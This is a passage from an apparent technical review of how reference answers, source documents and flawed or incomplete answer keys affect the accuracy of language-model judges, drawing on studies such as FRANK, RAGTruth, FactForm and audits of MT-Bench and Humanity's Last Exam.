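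Kumar and colleagues compared these options in October 2026. They kept the judge, its instructions and the scoring the same, and changed only the material in the prompt.

### A stronger judge or a source document

The simplest comparison used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 100 from each of its 11 datasets. Without the source document, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 0.575, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.565 and Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.587, all only a little better than guessing. With the document, all three scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Switching from Gemini to Opus, which costs 10 to 17 times as much, recovered almost none of the accuracy lost by leaving out the document.

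The gap was just as clear on RAGTruth, where the judges had to quote the faulty text. Opus had an F1 of 0.217 without the retrieved passages, while Gemini had 0.336 with them. Judges without the passages flagged 73% to 80% of the text in replies that contained no errors. In a separate test, adding a check for contradictions within the reply cut false alarms but also lowered the share of errors found from 65% to 30%, because a reply can be false without contradicting itself.

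Min and colleagues found a similar gap on biographies in 2023. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their three judges cover a narrow range of ability. A model that has learned more about a subject could presumably judge more claims from memory, but even that model would have to be shown which passages an assistant retrieved.

Showing the judge the source helps it find some kinds of error but makes others harder to find. The researchers sorted 49 error types by how much of the evidence for them lies outside the candidate. When all the evidence was outside, showing the source raised the share of errors found by 21 points on average. When all of it was in the candidate's text, as with a grammar mistake, the source lowered that share by 10 points. The source also barely helped on summaries of long documents, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge couldn't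 use such a long text.

### One acceptable answer or many

To compare sources with references, Kumar and colleagues used FRANK, a set of news summaries in which people labeled the accuracy of each sentence. Each article also comes with a human-written reference summary. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 632 sentences from 310 summaries, about half of them containing errors, under four conditions. The table shows the results. The 95% figure follows from the other two numbers in its row.

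| Shown with the candidate | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The judge found slightly fewer errors with the article than with no material, but the article helped because the judge faulted fewer correct sentences. Adding the reference summary brought most of those false alarms back. Of the judge's complaints, 54% were justified with no material, 74% with the article and 58% with both, so adding the summary removed about four-fifths of the improvement from the article.

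Kumar and colleagues believe this happens because a reference summary is only one of many acceptable summaries. Suppose the reference summary for the newspaper story about the ferry is "Passenger numbers rose by 25% in 2024." A candidate summary mentions the ferry's second boat, which is in the story but not in the reference. A judge with the story can confirm this detail, but one with only the reference may call it an invention.

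This account explains why a reference summary is a poor substitute for the article, but not why a judge that also has the article would still fault the sentence about the boat. The researchers suggest that the judge compares the two short summaries because that is easier than searching the article for a passage that may not exist. They label this as interpretation. Their measurements show only that the judge with both texts had a false-alarm rate closer to that of the judge with the reference alone.

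The figures could also mean that the judge sometimes required support in both texts. The instructions may have contributed too, since Shi and colleagues found that judges used a reference better when the prompt explained how to use it. Kumar and colleagues offer their prompts only on request, so readers can't check whether they told the judge that summaries could differ from the reference.

The result reversed on questions with a single correct answer. HaluEval, a benchmark of made-up content, pairs a correct answer to each question with a false one. On 500 pairs, Gemini had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 when given only the question and the candidate answer, 0.852 with a supporting passage added, and 0.919 with the reference answer added instead. Adding the reference to the passage raised the score by 0.051, to about 0.90, so even on these questions the judge did no better with both than with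 the reference alone.

Part of the reference's advantage comes from correct candidates repeating it, which leaves the judge little to fault. False answers allow a fairer comparison. The judge caught 88% of them with the reference and 85% with the passage.

The score of 0.645 may also make both materials look more useful than they are. When the researchers removed the question and showed only the candidate answer, the score rose to 0.790. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers with the question in the prompt and 20% without it. Kumar and colleagues think the question led the judge to recall its own answer and use it as a reference. This is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording, but it would match what Krumdick and colleagues saw when judges relied on their own wrong answers.

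Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference answer helps the judge when only one answer is acceptable and hurts when the reference is one of many acceptable answers. Subramanian's mixed results on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 are consistent with this.

### How far to trust the summary result

The evidence that reference summaries are harmful comes from one collection of news summaries, FRANK, and one judge, Gemini. The researchers ran the two conditions with a reference three times and got nearly the same scores, so the effect isn't due to a lucky run, but it could still be specific to Gemini or FRANK. All three researchers work for the company Hosho, and nobody outside it has repeated the experiment.

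The scoring is also uncertain because a small language model decided whether each of the judge's free-text complaints referred to a given sentence. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated this matching on a sample of FRANK complaints, it counted 72% of the marked errors as caught when the judge had the article and 75% when it didn't, compared with 91% and 96% under the original matcher. Both conditions dropped by about the same amount, so stricter matching alone wouldn't create or remove a gap between them. No person checked any of the matching decisions.

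The judge also read each summary three times, and a complaint from any reading counted. This adds false alarms in every condition, so a judge that read each summary once would probably fault fewer than 80% of correct sentences.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each run, in a private repository with no outside timestamp. Of the 81 parts of these predictions that they tested, 32 met the numerical threshold they had set, and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed. The two predictions about reference summaries succeeded, but the researchers wrote the first after seeing how the judge did with no supporting text and with the article, and the second after seeing how it did with the reference alone. The HaluEval comparison was exploratory, and they made no prediction for it.

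### Sources and references in historical research

Few other studies vary what the judge sees. ContextualJudgeBench, a 2025 test of judges that assess answers using supplied documents, always includes the documents. Kumar and colleagues point out that it therefore can't show how much the documents help.

Pellet, Perez and Puren (2026) report a small independent test in *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic*, a set of questions about French parliamentary debates and newspapers from 1887. A historian marked 50 model-written answers, 20 as correct and 30 as incorrect. A judge then marked the same answers twice, once with a reference answer and once with the source documents.

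| Judge given | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 10 of 20 | 6 of 30 |
| Source documents | 0 of 20 | 16 of 30 |

The judge agreed with the historian on 34 of the 50 answers whether it saw a reference answer or the documents, but it made opposite mistakes in the two cases. With the reference, it rejected half the correct answers, which fits the idea that a good answer to an open question can differ from the reference. With the documents, it rejected no correct answers but accepted more than half the wrong ones.

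The second weakness didn't appear on FRANK, where the judge with the article still caught 84% of faulty sentences. The instructions may explain the difference. Pellet and colleagues asked the judge whether an answer was consistent with the documents, and in the two-label version they counted partly correct answers as incorrect. An answer can be consistent with the documents and still leave out half of what the question asked. In that case the judge can use the source alone to check whether the answer is true, but needs a reference or a list of required points to check whether it is complete.

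These figures come from one historian, and a model wrote the reference answers. The researchers also didn't test the judge with both the source and a reference answer, so we don't know whether the two kinds of mistake would cancel out or add up.

A judge can also read a source too strictly. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a November 2026 pilot study, a standard measure called RAGAS flagged at least one unsupported statement in all 20 replies it checked, including five that the author considered faultless. RAGAS counts anything the source doesn't state as unsupported, even arithmetic on the source's own figures. So if the newspaper story gave only the two passenger totals, RAGAS would fault a correct reply of 25% to the ferry question.

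### Sources and references in translation

Translation provides more evidence, because researchers have long had both the source (the original sentence) and a reference (a human translation of it). A sentence can have many correct translations, so by Kumar and colleagues' account a reference should do harm here too.

*Lost in the Source Language* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a judge ranked translation systems in the same order as human experts. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison with models that reason at length before answering, and averaged two measures of agreement with experts. The first three rows of the table come from the 2024 study and the other four from the 2025 study. The studies use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a row.

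| Judge | Source | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.7 | 88.7 | 84.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.9 | 78.8 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.8 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 68.3 | 66.9 | 67.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 61.1 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 54.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |

The older and smaller judges did best with the reference alone. Huang and colleagues conclude that these models couldn't fully use their knowledge of two languages when judging, and that the original sentence sometimes confused them. The two large reasoning models did best with the source alone. Zhan and colleagues think stronger reasoning lets a model compare texts across languages. They also note that the human experts had scored the translations without a reference, which would favour a judge that also works without one.

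In every row, the judge did better with the more helpful of the two texts alone than with both. The same was true of the two other models in the 2024 study. Some of the differences are small, but none of the nine judges gained overall from having the second text.

Kumar and colleagues found a related weakness in Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it judged translations from English, showing it the original sentence lowered the share of errors it found by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian. They suggest that the judge reads these languages less well than English, and that the source drew its attention to meaning and away from other errors.

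Two 2026 papers found smaller effects. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Gemini 3 Flash judged translations against the source, and adding a reference changed its agreement with people by less than 0.07, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, a reference slightly improved the judge's agreement with people on all five qualities tested. For example, the rank correlation for fidelity rose from 0.41 to 0.46.

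None of these studies shows a loss as large as the one on news summaries. A likely reason is that a translation has to cover the whole original, while a summary leaves most of it out. Each correct phrase in a translation should therefore have a counterpart in the reference, even if the wording differs, but a correct sentence in a summary may not. If so, the number of acceptable answers matters less than whether the reference covers everything a correct candidate might say.

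A reference translation can still mislead by resolving an ambiguity in the original. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) gives the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal could be either man's. If the human translator decided it was Mohan's, a judge that follows the reference may mark down a translation that keeps the ambiguity, even though the original is ambiguous too.

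They also tested whether a scoring system relies more on the source or the reference when it has both. For 6,902 good translations, they replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example. The average score from COMET, a model trained to score translations, fell by 0.04 when the source was wrong and by 0.44 when the reference was wrong. Two newer scoring models reacted 1.5 and 1.3 times as strongly to a wrong reference as to a wrong source, although one of them gave the two texts about equal weight on translations out of English.

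Kumar and colleagues suspected the same bias toward the reference in Gemini. But COMET is a specialised scoring model, and an unrelated sentence differs far more from a candidate than a valid alternative translation would. The test shows which text the scoring models depend on, but not how often a good reference causes them to score a translation wrongly.

Gain and colleagues argue that removing the source because a judge scores better without it would hide the judge's weakness instead of fixing it. They suggest having the judge assess the candidate against the source before it sees the reference. This would also suit summaries, because the judge would have to look for the second boat in the newspaper story before seeing that the reference doesn't mention it. They haven't tested the idea and warn that it may not work.

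A reference answer may help a judge assess open-ended answers when the judge also has marking rules. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three judges marked essays from the Thai bar exam. Agreement between them, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 when they had both the grading regulation and a model answer. It fell to 0.57 without the regulation and 0.47 without the model answer. As with Shi and colleagues' judges, though, closer agreement doesn't prove greater accuracy.

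### Irrelevant, buried and shortened sources

Kumar and colleagues used RAGTruth to test several ways of supplying the source to the judge, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first test replaced the true source with another question's source of the same length. The judge found more errors than it had with no source, 76% compared with 61%, but its false alarms also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free reply. The irrelevant text couldn't reveal anything about the reply, so the judge was making more complaints overall, and some of the extra ones matched real errors. With the true source, it found 92% of errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free reply.

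Mixing the true source with irrelevant documents did much less damage. The share of errors found fell from 92% to 90% with two extra documents, 89% with five and 87% with ten. The researchers had expected ten documents to remove at least half the benefit of the source, but about 85% of it remained. For a system that retrieves passages automatically, including a few irrelevant passages with the right one is therefore a much smaller problem than missing the right one.

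Next they shortened the source to the three sentences most closely related to each claim in the reply, which together made up 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of errors with this extract and 92.7% with the full source.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge still found 87.0% of errors, or 94% of what it found with the full source, when the researchers instead removed the related sentences. The false alarms are more informative. They rose only from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free reply with the extract but nearly tripled without the related sentences, so the judge needs those sentences mainly to recognise what is correct.

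*Expect the Unexpected* (2025), a benchmark of questions about long financial documents, gives its judge a reference solution and only the relevant passages, because models tend to do worse as their prompts get longer. *Expect the Unexpected* argues that this makes judging easy enough for a weaker model, but doesn't compare it with showing the judge the full document.

Having the judge summarise the source for itself is a poor alternative. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to restate the source before it assessed summaries of long documents, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful. On short question answering, restating the source made almost no difference.

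Once the relevant evidence has been found, checking a reply against it may not require a large language model. The researchers built a checker from a small model that decides only whether one statement follows from another. On 390 RAGTruth replies, it found 93% of errors, about the same as Gemini, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it wrongly flagged 92% of correct summaries that reworded their source, so it suits replies that stay close to the original wording.

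Two changes to the instructions also reduced false alarms. One was to state exactly what counted as an error. In an after-the-fact analysis, this removed an average of 3.6 false alarms per error-free reply, while access to the source accounted for the whole increase in errors found.

The other was to number the sentences of the source and require the judge to cite one for each complaint. False alarms fell 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free reply, while the share of errors found fell by only half a point. The researchers had predicted a 25% reduction in false alarms, and the result comes from a single run on 166 replies. They introduced the numbering and the citations together, so either could be responsible. Citations also let readers of the critique look up the numbered sentence and check whether it supports the complaint.

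## What happens when the reference is missing or incomplete?

Many judges work without a reference because nobody has written an answer to the question or found a document that covers it, and these judges tend to pass too many answers. Even when a reference exists, it may be out of date or leave out correct answers. Judges tend to reject too many answers when their list of correct ones is incomplete.

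### Judges without a reference are too generous

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. They first measured how much each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human marks on a sample of the answers.

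The 85% comes from the most extreme setting, so we can't infer much from it about the typical judge. But a developer can't tell in advance which setting is extreme. Kranti and Vajjala therefore recommend testing a judge against references on a sample of answers before using it without references. If half the verdicts on the sample change when the judge is given the right answer, its other verdicts are unreliable too.

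Judges without a reference also give generous scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate single responses without a reference, using a sample of 5,000 prompts. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale, apparently because most responses look good when a judge reads them in isolation.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) compares the share of answers each judge passed with the share that were correct. Eleven judges, including Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, marked answers from three smaller models. All eleven passed more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. The excess was at most 7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but at least 11 on MMLU Pro, a set of harder multiple-choice questions.

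Judges might be generous only when they don't know the answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges without a correct reference did much worse on questions they couldn't answer, and *Do Before You Judge* seems to show the same. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 88.8% on questions it had answered correctly and 32.7% on the others.

Much of that gap may come from the score itself. This F1 measures how well the judge identifies right answers, so it depends on how many of the candidates are right. If a share p of them is right, a judge that passes everything has a precision of p and a recall of 1, which gives:

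F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

The figure is 89% when 80% of the candidates are right and 33% when 20% are. The questions a judge can answer are often easy ones that the candidates also got right, so even a judge that never rejected anything could show a similar gap.

The researchers dealt with this by separating cases where the candidate was right from cases where it was wrong. They looked at MMLU Pro questions that the judge had answered correctly and the candidate had not. Gemini 2.0 Flash did well on these, but Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60%, accepting many wrong answers from other models to questions they had answered correctly themselves.

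### How a judge's mistake becomes the answer key

The simplest substitute for a missing reference is the judge's own answer, which Zheng and colleagues used for mathematics questions. *Do Before You Judge* also prompts the judge to solve the question again and compare its result with both the reference and the candidate answer.

This should stop a judge from being led astray by the candidate's reasoning, provided its own answer is right. If the answer is wrong, it becomes a faulty key. Take the earlier question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3, where the correct answer is 67:

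1. The judge answers the question alone, forgets to subtract the multiples of 6, and writes 50 + 33 = 83.
2. The program pastes 83 into the judging prompt under the heading "Reference Answer". The heading gives no sign that the number is unchecked.
3. A student submits the correct solution, 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. The judge sees that 67 differs from 83 and rejects it. Its critique may even tell the student to remove the subtraction.
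4. Another student also forgets the overlap and submits 83. The judge passes this answer because it matches.

Without the faulty key, the judge would have had to follow the first student's working and might have realised why the 16 was there.

As a rough example, suppose a judge grades one candidate answer to each of 100 questions by comparing it with its own answer. The judge answers 60 questions correctly and never makes a mistake when comparing two answers. Suppose also that half the candidates are right, both on those 60 questions and on the other 40. The judge's verdicts on the 60 are all correct. On the other 40, it rejects all 20 right candidates and most of the 20 wrong ones, but passes those that share its mistake, say six. That makes 74 correct verdicts, 20 false alarms and 6 false acceptances. Using its own answers makes the judge strict, and all the false alarms are on questions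 it answered incorrectly.

The benefit therefore depends on how good the judge is at the task. On MMLU Pro, *Do Before You Judge* found that judges gained from using their own answers only if they could answer more than about half the questions correctly. The researchers expect this threshold to differ on other datasets.

Their main result is that a model's skill at judging tracks its skill at answering more closely when it writes its own references. The correlation between the two skills rose by about 0.35 on average, after allowing for whether the candidate answer was right. This makes it easier for a developer to choose a judge, by picking the model that answers best. But a higher correlation doesn't mean better verdicts, because it can also rise when a judge's wrong answers spoil verdicts that would otherwise have been right, as happened when GPT-4o judged with its own answers in the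 finance test.

### Rewriting the candidate into a reference

*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the reference by correcting the candidate answer. The reference should then differ from the candidate only where something needed fixing, which should keep the judge from objecting to harmless differences on open-ended requests.

In this method, a model first receives the request, the candidate and a quality to improve, such as fluency, and rewrites the candidate. The judge then scores the original by comparing it with the rewrite. When there are two candidates, the program picks one at random to rewrite and shows the model the other as guidance, with a warning that it may contain mistakes.

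The table shows the Kendall correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores, which measures how similarly the two sets rank the same items.

| Task | No reference | Human-written reference | Rewritten candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.336 |
| Translation | 0.346 | 0.415 | 0.407 |
| Describing data in words | 0.380 | 0.374 | 0.379 |
| Story endings | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.251 |

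The rewritten candidate made little difference except in translation, where a human reference worked slightly better. Its clearest advantage was on story endings, where the human reference made the results much worse. The drop was even larger for a Llama 3.1 8B judge trained for the task, which fell from 0.257 with no reference to 0.088 with a human one.

In one example, a story begins with a two-year-old eating an apple. In the human-written ending, the child chokes at a party. In the candidate ending, which is clumsily written, he drops some apples and struggles to pick them up. People gave the candidate 3.8, but GPT-4 gave it 1, both when it had no reference and when the reference was the choking ending. GPT-4 gave it 3 when the reference was a smoother version of the candidate's plot.

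Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 choose between pairs of replies. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general requests, GPT-4 agreed with people on 70.9% of pairs with no reference, 67.7% with its own direct answer as the reference and 72.9% with a rewritten candidate. On LLMBar, where a reply usually either follows the instruction or doesn't, it scored 72.6% with no reference, 79.9% with its direct answer and 79.0% with a rewritten candidate. Extra computation doesn't explain these gains, since a majority vote over three judgments without a reference reached only 71.9% on AlpacaFarm and 74.9% on LLMBar.

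Which model writes the reference seems to matter more than the method it uses. When Llama wrote the references for the Llama judge, switching from direct answers to rewritten candidates raised average accuracy on three sets of pairs from 65.1% to 65.9%. When GPT-4 wrote them, accuracy was 68.8% with direct answers and 70.4% with rewritten candidates.

A rewritten candidate also can't reveal an error that the rewriting model misses. If the model finds no problem with 50 + 33 = 83, it will keep the number, and the candidate will match its corrected version when the judge compares them. A direct answer might avoid the mistake, because the model writes it without seeing the candidate. Rewriting therefore suits questions of style and quality better than questions of fact.

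Sometimes the rewriting step decides the verdict. In another of the paper's examples, the request was to classify the words "happy" and "joyful", and one of the two candidates was "Emotions". The rewritten reference was also "Emotions", which left little to judge, and GPT-4 correctly preferred the identical candidate.

### Correct answers that the list leaves out

Datasets of short factual questions usually come with a list of accepted answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies what happens to correct answers that aren't on the list.

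Human annotators considered 26 answers factually correct even though a dataset's labels marked them as wrong. Judges given only the reference list scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, where 1 is fully correct. Judges given facts retrieved from elsewhere scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

In a larger set of 624 answers, a judge that relied on the list rejected 66 correct answers and accepted 5 wrong ones. Most of the mistaken rejections happened because the lists were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

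Legal questions show a similar imbalance. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers with official ones, and two of the researchers then marked the answers themselves. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Of the answers it rejected, 28% were right, while about 1% of those it accepted were wrong. Some of the rejected answers agreed with the official one but were less specific.

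False alarms can also distort a comparison between two methods. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests whether a first-token cue helps models recall facts. Its judge rejected 13 correct responses in a checked sample, nine of them from models given the cue. As a result, the cue's estimated average benefit was 20.1 points with the judge's labels, compared with about 23.1 with the checked labels.

Feng and colleagues describe a less obvious problem. Many systems estimate the probability that each answer is right and withhold answers whose probability falls below a threshold. Developers choose between rules for setting these probabilities by comparing their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and a label of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

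Suppose a system gives a correct answer, to which rule A assigns a probability of 0.72 and rule B assigns 1.00. With the true label of 1, A's squared error is 0.08 and B's is 0, so B is better. If the list omits the answer, the label becomes 0. A's error is now 0.52 and B's is 1.00, so the more cautious rule looks much better. In general, replacing a true label Y with a label s changes A's error minus B's by:

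−2 × (p_A − p_B) × (s − Y)

Here p_A and p_B are the two probabilities, and the change is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56. Each correct answer missing from the list favours whichever rule was less confident in it, so these errors can add up rather than cancel.

The researchers saw this in a pilot with 141 answers. They labelled the answers by exact matching, which accepts an answer only if its wording agrees with the list, and which marked 48 of the 115 correct answers as wrong. At a threshold of 0.8, the rules chosen with these labels let through 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than the system's unadjusted probabilities did, while blocking only 7.8 more wrong ones. In a second test on new questions, the effect was in the same direction but much smaller, and could have been chance. Exact matching is also an extreme case. When the researchers pooled the pilot answers, the labels from every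 model judge they tried led to the same rule as the human labels.

### Trusting matches and checking mismatches

To reduce false alarms, Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm. It accepts a match with the list as proof but treats a mismatch as a reason to look further. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads only the question, writes up to three Wikipedia searches and condenses the results into a short factual note. If the results don't settle the question, the note says so.
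2. The judge receives the question, the list, the note and the candidate. If the candidate matches the list, it scores 1.
3. If there is no match, the judge consults the note. The candidate scores 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
4. If the note doesn't help, a partly matching or less precise candidate gets partial credit. For a completely different answer, the judge falls back on its own knowledge, and the score is 0.75 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "incorrect".
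5. A false statement about the very thing the question asks cuts the score to a quarter, even if the candidate matches the list.

The judge also estimates the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the candidate, and this estimate makes up a tenth of the final score.

Searching without the candidate answer prevents a wrong answer from biasing the results toward pages that seem to support it. This also saves money, because one note can be reused for every candidate answer to the same question.

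The researchers finalized the method and then tested it on 998 new answers from five older systems, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the judge. Annotators labelled 400 of the answers after looking up the facts themselves, without seeing the reference lists. This avoids a weakness of the finance test and *VerifyBench*, where the people marking the answers had the same references as the judges.

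The table shows how much credit each grader gave to wrong answers and how much it withheld from right ones. Lower is better in every column.

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Judge with the list, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| Judge with the list, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
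| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

Compared with the correct-or-incorrect judge, FactForm withheld less than half as much credit from right answers but gave more credit to wrong ones. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if the lists have many gaps, as they did here. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong in the dataset were correct, while about 4% of those marked right were wrong. On answers marked right, the correct-or-incorrect judge did better than FactForm.

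The retrieved facts account for only part of the improvement. Without the note, FactForm's average error was 0.087, still well below the 0.112 of the best judge that had only the list. Much of the benefit therefore came from the form itself, which lets the judge use its own knowledge when the list doesn't provide an answer. Giving the note to the ordinary judges also lowered their errors, to between 0.095 and 0.097.

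The result may also depend on the judge. With GPT-6.1 Terra in place of DeepSeek, FactForm had an average error of 0.071 on the 285 answers that every method scored, while the ordinary judges had about 0.05. The difference could be chance, and most of these answers were less disputed, but these scores give no evidence that FactForm reduces errors for every model. FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer as an ordinary judge with the list.

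The note can also mislead the judge. For a question about which number on the Beaufort scale corresponds to a gale, the list correctly gives 8. A candidate answered 9, but because the note loosely described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9, FactForm scored this wrong answer 0.98.

### References that have gone out of date

A reference can go out of date. Another question in the same test asks for the largest city in Ohio. The list gives Cleveland, which used to be the largest, but the answer is now Columbus. The judge with only the list scored "Columbus" 0. FactForm found no match, consulted the note and gave the answer full marks.

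An outdated list can also make a judge accept an outdated answer. The candidate answer "Cleveland" matches the list, so FactForm would score it 1 without consulting the note. Only the later check for false statements could lower the score. Trusting matches works well when a list is incomplete, but it's riskier when the facts change. For questions about populations, officeholders or records, it would be safer to consult the note even after a match.

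Looking up current facts can cause the opposite mistake. Feng and colleagues point out that the note reflects Wikipedia on the day of the search, while the question may be about an earlier time. If a question asks for Ohio's largest city in 1950 and the note names only the current one, a judge could mark a correct answer wrong. Both the question and the reference need a date before a judge can compare them properly.

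The effect of a gap also depends on what the reference lists. A missing entry in a list of correct answers leads to false alarms. In Shah and colleagues' test with internet standards, the reference listed documents that had been replaced, so missing entries led judges to accept outdated citations.

### Claims that Wikipedia doesn't support

*FActScore* and similar methods count a claim against the writer if the article doesn't mention it, as with the cello claim in the five-claim example. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by checking the same claims against two references.

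One study tested five training methods meant to make models more factual, all applied to Llama 3.1 8B. It first used VeriScore, which compares each claim with web search results. The same verifier then checked the claims against passages from a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, using the article on the person each claim was about. The comparison covers 489 people.

Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported, while nearly all the claims supported by Wikipedia also had support on the web. Checking against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the average number of supported claims per biography from 12.0 to 5.5 for the original model, before any of the five methods was applied. Precision, the share of claims with support, fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. For every method that produced long biographies, precision fell by about 20 points.

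The original model made nearly 28 claims per biography, and a judge with only the Wikipedia passages would object to about 22 of them as unsupported. At least six of those 22 had support on the web, which means close to 30% of the judge's objections would be unfair. That is about the same as the share of correct answers among those marked wrong in FactForm's test.

The missing claims lowered some methods' scores more than others, which changed the ranking. FactGRPO and FLAME scored slightly below the original model with web search and above it with Wikipedia. FactGRPO's improvement with Wikipedia was statistically significant. A developer using Wikipedia could therefore have concluded that FactGRPO made the model more precise, while one using web search would have seen no gain. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the source of evidence affected scores more than changing the training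 method did.

Wikipedia's omissions may not explain the whole drop. The verifier saw only the passages that a search program picked from the article, so some claims marked unsupported may have had support elsewhere in it. In *FActScore*, Min and colleagues found that missing passages caused most of the errors they examined.

The verifier can also miss evidence it has. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims after reading the search results. Where their labels matched, they agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. This suggests that even the higher scores from web search were too low, though the percentages don't give the overall error rate because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims.

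The claim about Ines Corvo's cello playing could therefore be labeled "not supported" because the article leaves it out, because the search program returned other passages, or because the judge missed the right one. The label would be the same in each case, so it doesn't show that the claim is false.

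## What happens when the reference is wrong?

One question in MT-Bench asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference answer, which GPT-4 wrote, is 0. It starts from the right formula:

Area = ½ × |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|

With these coordinates, the formula gives:

½ × |0 × (1 − 3) + (−1) × (3 − 0) + 3 × (0 − 1)| = ½ × |0 − 3 − 3| = 3

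GPT-4 dropped the minus sign from the middle term, got 0 + 3 − 3 = 0, and concluded that the three points lie on one line. They don't, because (0, 0) and (3, 3) are on the line y = x and (−1, 1) isn't. A judge that relies on this reference will mark the correct answer, 3, as wrong, and may tell the student in its critique that there is no triangle.

Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 mathematics and reasoning references in MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent (37.5%, though given as 35% in the first version of their paper). Inflection AI had pointed out in 2024 that many of the references were wrong. Anyone who used the original references was grading partly against false answers.

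### Errors in other answer keys

MT-Bench is an extreme case, because a model wrote the key, but keys written by experts also contain errors. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many disciplines. Subject experts checked each question, answer and worked solution, with help from models. They passed 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

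Not all 1,143 answers were wrong, since some revisions changed only the question or the worked solution. But about half the answers in the items that failed the first check were wrong or hard to verify. One question was about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate if the two models are identical. The answer key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that hardware arithmetic varies slightly, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

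Correcting the errors raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 14.4% to 52.5% on text-only items with a revised question or answer. Across all text-only items, the seven models in the results table gained between 8 and 12 points, and their order stayed the same apart from one broken tie. These gains may be somewhat inflated because the reviewers used models' answers to help find suspect items, which makes a wrong reference answer easier to notice when the models are right than when they make the same mistake.

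*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database-query questions in which correcting the questions and references changed the ranking of methods.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys by comparing strong and weak models. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, including JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, which Subramanian used to test judges. Stronger models normally agree with the key more often. If they agree with it less often, the key is probably wrong. For each item, the researchers fitted this curve:

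P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

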